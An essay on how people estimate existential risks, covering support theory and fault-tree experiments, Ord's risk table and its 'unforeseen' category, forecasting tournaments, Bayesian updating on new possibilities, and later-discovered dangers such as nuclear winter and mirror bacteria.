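The doctors' experiment was a test of a general account of such judgements, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, had published the year before. In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, and two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead. They call each description a hypothesis, and suppose that it has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than its rival B is

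P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

The theory also has a rule about detail. If A is a broad description, such as "an accident", and B and C are more specific descriptions that together cover the same cases, then

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Describing "an accident" as "a traffic accident or any other accident" tends to increase its support, and judging the two parts separately tends to increase their total support further. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Redelmeier and colleagues compare it to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed.

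The formula fits the doctors' answers. If the two diagnoses on the short list have a combined support of 1, then "none of the above", which received 50 per cent, also has a support of 1. In the long list, the same possibilities received 69 per cent, which requires a support of about 2.2, since 2.2 / 3.2 is 0.69. Spelling out three diagnoses therefore more than doubled the apparent evidence for them.

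According to the theory, when two people judge opposite sides of a two-way question, their answers should add up to 100 per cent, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) share the same denominator. With more than two possibilities, the total should be more than 100 per cent. Suppose three outcomes are equally plausible, each with a support of 1. Someone who judges one of them on its own compares it with "anything else", which might have a support of only 1.5 rather than 2, and so answers 1 / 2.5, or 40 per cent. If three people each judge a different outcome this way, their answers add up to 120 per cent.

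Redelmeier and colleagues found this pattern when they asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had suffered a heart attack. They divided the physicians into four groups and asked each group how likely one possible outcome was. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer than that. Only one of these could happen, yet the averages added up to 164 per cent. When 149 medical students in Toronto judged the likelihood of either survival or death in hospital, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99.

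Idson, Krantz and colleagues, however, later reported experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* in which answers to two-way questions added up to more than 100 per cent in some cases and less in others. Support theory's formula cannot produce either result, so they proposed extending it. Their evidence undermines the formula more than it undermines the unpacking effect, which concerns what happens when a description becomes more detailed.

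### Why people overlook the missing branches

If people do not adjust fully for missing branches, they may have forgotten the causes that the list leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation and two that are more charitable.

One explanation is ambiguity, which Hirt and Castellan had proposed in 1988. The borders between branches are vague, so a person who sees no branch for the ignition system might count a worn spark plug under "other engine problems" rather than overlook it. "All other problems" then looks too small only because a neighbouring branch has absorbed some of its problems. The calculation of how large it should be assumes that the other branches still cover only what they did before.

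The other explanation is the tree's credibility. People might reasonably assume that whoever drew it knew about cars and gave every important cause its own branch. In that case they are sensible to infer a small figure for "all other problems", although the inference is false because the experimenter has removed branches.

Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree. They also observed separately which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. They concluded that availability, the tendency to judge by what comes to mind easily, is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that ambiguity can add to the problem.

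The medical experiments support this conclusion. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the Stanford result, because no doctor would classify appendicitis as a kind of gastroenteritis. Forgetting can't fully explain the Tel Aviv result, since the physicians could hardly have forgotten that a patient might live or die. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute that result to attention, with the physicians giving extra weight to whichever period the question mentioned.

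Redelmeier and colleagues also considered a version of the credibility explanation, in which doctors assume that nobody would ask about a diagnosis unless it was fairly likely. They accept that this may contribute, but the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, and their answers still added up to far more than 100 per cent. In a more direct check, Tversky and Koehler had asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People could see that the number was picked by chance, but the percentages across the digits still added up to more than 100.

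Knowledge reduces the error but does not remove it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate with a pruned fault tree than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing causes. This is consistent with what Fischhoff and colleagues found among mechanics. Experts can recall more of the missing causes, but they have to think to look for them.

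### From cars to human extinction

A mechanic who forgets about ignition systems will soon see a car with a faulty one. Repair records would also show how often each part fails, so anyone could check a doubtful estimate. There is no such record of human extinctions, and a researcher who has underestimated the catch-all category for twenty years will have seen no sign of the error.

Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates add up to more than 100 per cent, and that the excess is larger when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, by having people imagine 100 breakdowns. Someone estimating the chance of extinction this century has to judge the probability of a single event, so the mistake could be larger than it was with the cars.

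An experiment with search planners comes closer to this situation, because it also involved a single event and a catch-all. Thirty-two men with experience of planning searches estimated where a missing person might be in a fictional incident, with "outside the search area" as the catch-all. Men who first considered five ways the person could have left the area rated this possibility as more probable than men who first considered what might have happened inside it. A planner who had not considered those five ways might have kept searchers in the wrong place.

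In all these experiments, the missing items were things that the participants knew or could easily have worked out, and a reminder was enough to change their answers. Nobody can remind people of a danger that nobody has identified, so the experiments apply less directly to unforeseen risks than to known hazards that a particular list omits, such as the supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts that Bostrom left out of his Bangs. Someone who works from a list without these hazards will probably give them too little weight, even after reading about them elsewhere.

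The experiments support only an argument by analogy about unknown dangers. If people give too little weight to known causes that a list leaves out, they will probably also give too little to causes they have never heard of. This doesn't strictly follow. A writer who has thought hard about past surprises might list "something unforeseen" prominently and, because of that prominence, give it too much weight. An experimenter could not tell whether the weight was too high or too low, because unknown dangers have no full tree to compare with the pruned one.

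Fault-tree estimates and estimates of existential risk also differ in where the missing probability goes. In the fault-tree task, people are told to assume a breakdown and judge only its cause, so whatever probability they fail to give to "all other problems" goes to the named causes, which a short list may therefore exaggerate. Estimates of existential risk usually include the possibility that no catastrophe happens. Suppose an analyst puts the named dangers at 10 per cent and everything else at 2, but would have put everything else at 5 after seeing a longer list. The missing 3 points go to survival, so the short list may make the future look safer than the analyst would otherwise have judged it.

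A longer list does not always give a better estimate. In the Stanford experiment, two groups of doctors disagreed, but the results did not show which group was closer to the truth. In Tel Aviv, where the researchers could compare the answers with published death rates, every group had overestimated the outcome it was asked about. Separate estimates for twenty vividly described catastrophes could likewise add up to far too much, even if none of the categories overlap. A table of existential risks could both exaggerate the named dangers and understate the unnamed ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

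Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to remove the effect. They advise doctors to break down broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than compare one specific diagnosis with all the others lumped together. Someone estimating existential risk could also write down dangers before looking at a published list, and estimate the total risk separately from its parts. People tend to give more consistent answers to questions with only two possible outcomes, such as "Will humanity survive the century or not?", though Idson and colleagues show that even these answers can be inconsistent.

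The advice is harder to follow for the catch-all. An analyst could divide "something unforeseen" into unforeseen dangers from biology, physics, machines and the way societies are organised. According to support theory, this would tend to raise the judged probability of the catch-all, even though the analyst would know no more about any of the four than before. The higher figure might correct for earlier neglect, or it might be a product of the wording. The researchers in the car experiment could settle the matter by looking at the branches they had cut off, but the analyst has no complete list to check against.

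## Ord's table: a probability for the unforeseen

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated how likely each of eleven kinds of danger was to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. One of the eleven is a catch-all category, "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", meaning dangers of human origin that nobody has yet identified. He put their combined chance at 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war.

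### The eleven estimates

Michael Dickens reproduces Ord's figures in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. "Unaligned" artificial intelligence (AI) means AI whose aims conflict with human values.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
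| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |

Of the last two rows, "other anthropogenic risks" is the one that covers known dangers. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists them as dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes that spacecraft might bring back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord could have estimated these five separately, but he could not have divided the unforeseen row in the same way, because it covers risks he had not thought of.

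The 2 per cent for "other" risks covers five dangers, so they average 0.4 per cent each, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. As Aird points out, Ord must therefore think at least one of them is much more dangerous than nuclear war, perhaps dystopias or nanotechnology. The table doesn't show this, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers will give these dangers less weight than if each had its own row.

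Ord's table has no row for unforeseen natural risks, but humanity's long survival already puts a low upper limit on their probability, so a separate row would add very little.

The table may still have a gap. Aird cannot tell whether "unaligned AI" includes, for example, a system that obeys a malicious operator. Ord mentions deliberate misuse of AI in the book, so it does not count as unforeseen, and it is not among his five "other" risks. If his 10 per cent for unaligned AI also excludes misuse, the table has no row for it, just as Bostrom's list of Bangs had no place for supervolcanoes.

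### Adding the rows

The eleven figures add up to about 19.0 per cent. This would be the total risk if no two of the catastrophes could both happen. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₁) ≈ 17.8 per cent

where p₁ to p₁₁ are the eleven estimates. Ord's own figure for the total is 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent. The difference could come from rounding. The true total would also be lower than 17.8 per cent if a world that is careful enough to avoid one catastrophe is likely to avoid others.

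The "unforeseen" and "other" rows together make up 28 per cent of the sum, and the unforeseen row alone about 18 per cent. Dropping the unforeseen row because nobody can study it would remove more risk from the table than dropping nuclear war, climate change and every natural danger combined.

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives the unforeseen row, estimated at 1 in 30, a range from about 1 to 10 per cent. Aird finds even this surprisingly precise, and thinks that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain after years of research. A reader of Aird's essay suggested that the factor of three comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number off by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This would explain the factor for estimates such as 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 30 is not a power of ten, so for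 the unforeseen row the factor must reflect Ord's confidence in his own judgement.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of his estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but the changes for pandemics and AI were too mixed for him to say whether those risks had risen or fallen. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none of the risks had changed much.

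Ord distinguished between changes in a danger and changes in what people know about it. Lower greenhouse gas emissions had reduced the danger from climate change itself. Separately, extreme warming had come to look less likely because climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. Ord did not revisit the row for unforeseen risks, and it is hard to think of a comparable measurement that could have changed his estimate there.

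### Other estimates of the unknown

Very few people have published a figure for unknown existential risks. Dickens cites a 2018 survey by Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard, who found only one source that considered them. That source, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" in the next hundred years at 0.1 per cent, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure.

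| Danger | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology, or engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 0 to 10% | 10% |
| Unknown, or unforeseen | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The two sources give nearly the same estimate for asteroids, for which astronomers have good data. Their estimates for supervolcanoes and for engineered diseases differ by a factor of more than three hundred, so the thirtyfold gap for unknown dangers is not unusual.

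Their estimates are closer when unforeseen risks are compared with nuclear war. Ord considers unforeseen risks about 33 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong consider them 20 times as likely. Apart from AI, and three other dangers for which they declined to give figures, Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates add up to 0.13 per cent. Unknown consequences account for more than three quarters of that. If AI, the danger they felt least able to estimate, adds the full 10 per cent, the share of unknown consequences falls to about 1 per cent.

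The forecasting group Samotsvety considered much smaller disasters in *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (2024). Its forecasters estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. "The unexpected" came third at 21 per cent, just behind war at 23 and natural pandemics at 22. One forecaster found it funny that the category ranked so high after the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong.

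Unlike the doctors and mechanics in the experiments, these forecasters did not neglect their catch-all. Nobody can yet tell whether 21 per cent is too high, but if an unlisted cause killed a million people, there would be many survivors to record it. Historians could also count past catastrophes that nobody had expected and work out how often they occur, as another of the forecasters suggested. This would give a base rate for surprises that kill a million people, though applying it to surprises that end humanity would require a large extrapolation.

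### Subtracting the named risks

Ord's figures make it possible to subtract the named risks from the total, which Bostrom did not attempt. The ten rows other than "unforeseen" add up to 15.7 per cent. Subtracting them from his total of 1 in 6 leaves 1.0 per cent, less than a third of the figure he gave for unforeseen risks, and the difference may be only rounding.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected figures for such a subtraction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. They included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mainly about politics and economics. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are dated.

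In a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last row and the sums are simple arithmetic on their figures.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
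| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes unrelated to humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |
| Remainder | 1.07% | 0.53% |

The remainder is 12 per cent of the total for catastrophe but 53 per cent for extinction. The larger share for extinction could be a considered view. Nuclear wars and plagues usually leave survivors, so someone trying to imagine everyone dying may suspect a cause that is not on the list.

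The remainder is still not an estimate of unforeseen risk, because it includes known dangers that have no row in the table, such as climate change and nanotechnology. Overlap between rows makes the remainder smaller, since a virus designed by an AI system could count under both AI and pathogens. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which not every participant answered.

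A bigger problem is that medians need not add up, even if every forecaster's own figures do. Suppose that three forecasters each consider three dangers, and that none of them believes in any unforeseen risk:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Ben | 1% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Chloe | 1% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

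The median parts add up to 3 per cent and the median total is 8, which leaves 5 per cent for unforeseen dangers, although all three forecasters rule these out. The error can also go the other way. If each forecaster gave nothing to a different one of the three dangers and 4 per cent to each of the other two, the medians would add up to 12 per cent against a total of 8. The safe method is to subtract each forecaster's parts from that forecaster's total and then take the median of the results.

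The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used this method to estimate AI's share of the total risk, in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of one from any cause, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67 per cent assuming rapid progress and about 30 per cent assuming slow progress.

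The remaining third in the rapid case covers everything other than AI, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, so we can infer little from it about unforeseen risk. Separating the causes may not be possible. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

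*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems also made such forecasts. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 per cent, and the chance of AI killing about a billion people by then at less than 5 per cent. This again leaves a remainder for all other causes combined.

Forecasters usually test their accuracy by setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford observes that this is unsatisfactory for predictions of human extinction. The 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. The participants who did this best tended to give lower probabilities of extinction, but Hadshar and the institute warn that nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future. This test seems especially weak for unforeseen risks, since a whole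 group can overlook the same danger.

### Do newer dangers look worse?

Dickens argues that unforeseen risks may deserve a higher probability than Ord's 1 in 30. The argument starts from Ord's own table, where the risks fall into three groups, each at least thirty times as dangerous as the one before. The three natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions) total about 0.01 per cent. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage total 0.3 per cent. The dangers that Ord classes as future risks, which include pandemics, AI and the "other" group, total about 15 per cent without the unforeseen row.

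In general, people recognised the more dangerous groups of risks later. Scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in Ord's book, so people today may be missing dangers that technology will create by 2130. If the trend continues, those dangers will be worse than any now on the list. Dickens is at most 50 per cent confident in the argument, and three groups of one person's estimates are weak evidence of a trend. Ord did not extrapolate it, since he gave unforeseen risks a third of the probability he gave AI.

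Dickens's favourite of several arguments against the conclusion is that AI may matter more than anything still undiscovered. A superintelligent machine could take control of the future away from humans, and an unknown technology probably would not. A friendly superintelligence might also protect humanity from almost every other danger. Dickens admits that something even more important than control of the future might exist, and that some dangers might defeat a superintelligence too. A friendly superintelligence also cannot prevent a disaster that happens before anyone builds it.

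Another reply is that people have already found all the important dangers and are unsure only about how each would unfold. A complete taxonomy could support this claim if known risks filled every category, which is why Dickens attempted the taxonomy he later abandoned. Its failure leaves the reply without its best evidence but does not refute it. Dickens rejects the reply mainly because people kept discovering new risks throughout the past century.

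A more damaging possibility is that newer dangers look worse only because people understand them less. In an interview, Ord gave the example of someone who first considers the size and violence of asteroids and might think extinction by impact quite likely. That person would lower the estimate on learning that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, but a new technology has no such record to correct the first impression.

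Errors of this kind could produce the whole pattern. Suppose twenty dangers each have a true chance of 1 per cent, and analysts have studied ten well and estimated them correctly. They know so little about the other ten that they put five at 10 per cent and five at 0.1 per cent. The five overestimates go to the top of the list and attract all the attention, while the five underestimates may not make the list at all. A reader would conclude that poorly understood dangers are ten times as likely as familiar ones, although all twenty are equally likely.

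Dickens is not persuaded, because modern technology is unprecedented and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. The near misses are good evidence about nuclear war, which is in the middle group, but they cannot show that the much higher estimates for the newest dangers are sound.

In a comment on the essay, Aird wrote that people once feared nuclear extinction through mechanisms that turned out not to deserve concern. Estimates of a danger can therefore fall as people study it, just as they can rise when people find a new mechanism. Another comment described a hypothetical 2070, after decades of advanced AI and biotechnology without disaster. People then would have good reason to lower their risk estimates for new technology in general, but this would not make today's higher estimates foolish, because nobody has that evidence yet.

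Finally, protection may improve before the unknown dangers arrive. Ord has said that this is the main reason he did not give unforeseen risks a higher probability, so his 1 in 30 is partly a forecast of how well people will prepare. Dickens accepts the point but notes that preparation may happen only because people worry about unknown risks now. Aird argues that future improvements are a reason for others to do less if governments would make them anyway, but not if they depend on people acting on arguments like Dickens's.

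A high figure for unforeseen risks would not by itself settle how to spend money. Aird thinks that Ord's estimates favour broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, over work on nuclear war or climate change alone, but he adds that a risk's size does not show how easily anyone can reduce it. He also disagrees with Dickens's view that thinking harder about risks would probably not help with future technology. People identified the dangers of AI and nanotechnology before the technology existed, so similar efforts might find others.

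A large unforeseen risk can weaken the case for reducing known ones. Dickens cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who showed that under certain assumptions a higher probability of extinction makes people less willing to work on preventing it. To see how this could happen, suppose a constant risk r of extinction applies in every century, so that humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. If someone permanently removes a danger of 1 per cent a century and all other dangers also total 1 per cent, the expected future doubles from 50 to 100 centuries. If the others total 20 per cent, it grows only from about 4.8 to 5. The size of the unforeseen risk therefore affects the value of work on every other risk in the table, unless people expect to reduce the unforeseen risk too.

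### Evidence and the catch-all

One of the Samotsvety forecasters remarked that Bayesian reasoning breaks down when the right categories are missing. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, the revised probability of H is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

To use the rule, a person needs to know how likely E would be if H were true. This is possible for a named danger. For example, if asteroids hit the Earth at a steady rate, an astronomer can calculate how likely a century without a large impact would be.

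Now let the hypothesis be C, "an unforeseen danger will destroy humanity this century". The probability of the evidence given C is an average over all the dangers that C could include, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can calculate this average without a list of those dangers, and a danger that could be listed would not be unforeseen.

Ignoring all other dangers, suppose C starts at Ord's 1 in 30 and humanity survives for fifty years. If the unforeseen risk was spread evenly over the century, half of it has passed, and the chance of such a catastrophe in the remaining fifty years is 1 in 59. If the risk depends entirely on technology that nobody can build until the second half of the century, the chance is still 1 in 30. If it came entirely from experiments in the first half, the chance is now zero. Fifty years of survival is consistent with all three answers, and calling the risk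 "unforeseen" is no reason to prefer one.

Two named dangers can still be compared despite this difficulty. P(E) depends on the catch-all, C, but it is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels out of the comparison. New evidence can show that pandemics have become more dangerous relative to nuclear war even if nobody knows how to assess C. It cannot by itself show how dangerous either is, because that depends on P(E).

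People can also learn about the catch-all from how well the search for dangers has gone, without knowing what the remaining dangers are. If researchers keep finding serious new dangers every few years, there are probably more to find, but there may be few left if many competent teams search for decades and find nothing.

### Making room for a new danger

Bayes' theorem also has no instructions for adding a possibility that someone had never considered. It only redistributes probability among possibilities that were there from the start. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for this situation in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities:

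P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here A and B are any two of the old possibilities, P is the probability before the discovery and P′ is the probability after it. The name comes from a comparison with ordinary learning, in which evidence rules out a possibility and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion. Under this rule, discovering a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

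A discovery can also divide an old possibility into finer ones without adding anything outside it. The probabilities of the finer possibilities should then add up to the probability of the old one. The two kinds of discovery lead to different versions of Ord's table.

Suppose researchers identify a new danger of human origin and estimate a 1 per cent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century. For simplicity, we can treat Ord's rows as mutually exclusive and add a row for no existential catastrophe, which starts at 81.01 per cent. If Ord's unforeseen row was meant to cover the danger, its 1 per cent comes out of that row and the others stay the same. If the danger lies outside everything Ord allowed for, every existing row shrinks by one hundredth of its value.

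| Possibility | Before | Carved out of "unforeseen" | Taken from every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.30% |
| The new danger | no row | 1% | 1% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 3.33% | 2.33% | 3.30% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 2% | 2% | 1.98% |
| All remaining dangers | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| No existential catastrophe | 81.01% | 81.01% | 80.20% |
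| Total existential risk | 18.99% | 18.99% | 19.80% |

If the new danger's probability comes out of the catch-all, the total risk stays the same. Ord had already counted the danger without naming it, and researchers who have identified it may now be able to prevent it. If every row contributes, the total risk rises by about 0.8 percentage points, because most of the new danger's probability comes from the row for survival. An analyst whose table had no catch-all would have to use this second method, so each discovery would raise the estimated total risk.

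The first method seems right for Ord, because his unforeseen row was meant to cover newly found dangers of human origin. But after three such discoveries the row would hold only a third of 1 per cent, and a fourth would make it negative. Well before then, an analyst should suspect that 1 in 30 was too low and raise it, which would also raise the total.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the relative probabilities of old possibilities may need to change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be at work, and concludes that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He had already considered both an affair and an innocent friendship,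 but an affair now seems less likely compared with a friendship, because thinking of the party has changed what the visit is evidence for.

The same could happen in Ord's table. If the new danger comes from biology, and laboratories were working towards it without noticing, the discovery also gives us reason to distrust their safety procedures. Engineered pandemics should then be rated more likely relative to nuclear war, which neither version of the table allows. The discovery might also change the unforeseen row in either direction. If the first team to look carefully found the danger within a few months, there are probably many more, and the row should grow even after losing 1 per cent. If the danger was found only after decades of thorough searching, the row should probably shrink by more than that 1 per cent.

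## Dangers found after the lists were made: nuclear winter and mirror bacteria

Researchers can compare an old list of existential risks with the dangers found later, though nobody can yet do this for today's lists. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines the list that the scientific establishment of 1930 would have drawn up for the next hundred years. It would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially the ones that humans create.

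### The list of 1930

*The Precipice* explains the omissions in a footnote, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces. Besides nuclear weapons, the list would lack engineered pandemics, because biologists did not demonstrate genetic engineering until the 1960s. It would also lack artificial intelligence, because computers did not yet exist and scientists did not seriously discuss AI or its risks until the 1950s. The idea that humans could warm the planet dates from 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and was not widely recognized as a risk until the 1980s.

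In Ord's table, the four omitted dangers (unaligned AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change) make up about 13.5 of the 15.7 percentage points that he gives to dangers he can name. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions and natural pandemics together make up about 0.02, so even a committee with perfect judgement about natural disasters would have considered only a tiny part of the risk he estimates.

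Global warming differs from the other three because more searching might have put it on the list. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had published his calculation 34 years earlier. No search of the scientific literature of 1930 would have turned up a fission bomb. Some fiction came closer. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) manufactured workers wipe out humanity. But a committee that took its dangers from fiction would also have had to consider Wells's Martians, and it had no good way of telling which stories to believe.

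The thought experiment is itself biased. Ord knows how the century turned out, so he can count the risks the committee would have missed, but he doesn't ask which ones it would have listed by mistake. Many scientists in 1930 feared that humanity was in hereditary decline, and a real committee might well have put that near the top of its list.

### Nuclear winter

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, published a list of possible disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979, just before the discovery of nuclear winter. He sorted them into five classes by how much they would destroy: the whole universe as a place to live, the Sun, the Earth, human life, and civilisation. He put changes of climate, such as ice ages, in the third class and war, including nuclear war, in the fourth.

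In a nuclear winter, war changes the climate. Asimov's book covered war and climate change in separate chapters, in different parts of the book. Neither chapter could have described how smoke from a nuclear war would change the climate, because nobody had worked that out yet. Classifying catastrophes by how much they destroy also gives readers little reason to connect entries in different classes.

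Scientists had already looked for effects of this kind. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of the long-term worldwide effects of a nuclear war. It covered damage to the ozone layer and the dust that explosions would throw up, but left out smoke. The Academy compared the dust with that of a large volcanic eruption and expected only a minor effect on the climate.

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks wrote an article on what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere, for a special issue of the environmental journal *Ambio*. Besides studying ozone, they estimated how much smoke would rise from burning forests, cities and oil, and found that it could block much of the sunlight for weeks.

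Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan followed this up in *Science* in December 1983, using models developed to study volcanic eruptions. In many of their simulated wars, with explosions totalling several thousand megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT), average light levels fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. A much smaller war could also cause months of frost, even in summer, if about 100 megatons exploded over large cities.

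These first models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so they could not show how winds would carry warmth from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder cooling from three-dimensional models, and the phrase "nuclear autumn" came into use. Both scientists thought the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely unlikely, but they still expected serious harm to agriculture.

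The dispute continues, now largely over how much soot a burning city produces and how much of it rises above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Xia and colleagues, who estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, with Reisner and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that fires would make less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the survivors much less able to deal with any other threat.

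Because "nuclear war" was already a category, scientists and governments had a reason to pay for studies of the aftermath, including the one in 1975, and *Ambio* probably would not have devoted an issue to a danger that nobody worried about. But naming the category after a weapon may also have kept attention on what comes out of the weapon, such as blast, radiation and dust, rather than on the smoke from burning targets. Chemists who knew about forest fires were better placed to think of the smoke than people who knew about bombs, but for 37 years none of them published the calculation.

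### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules reversed.

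In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with the article. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research centre that took part, the scientists worked in nine countries and included specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity. Stanford University (2024) reports that David Relman, a microbiologist, helped to organise the group.

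Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that members of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against. One of those members, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that she had been trying to make a mirror cell and had given up the year before, once she understood the risks (she is quoted in the Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*). Scientists who abandon a research programme have little to gain by exaggerating its dangers, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously, though it isn't evidence about how a mirror bacterium would behave.

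Their argument is that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and often fail to recognise reversed ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and most antibiotics, would often fail against mirror bacteria for the same reason. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore spread with few natural enemies and infect people, animals and plants whose defences respond poorly to it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by researchers at the National University of Singapore, notes that such an organism would also have a handicap, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. The argument therefore applies only to a mirror bacterium robust enough to survive outside the laboratory.

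#### How sure anyone can be

Hardly anyone seems to want a mirror organism. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone agrees about this. The disagreements are over how strong the evidence is and how much research to restrict.

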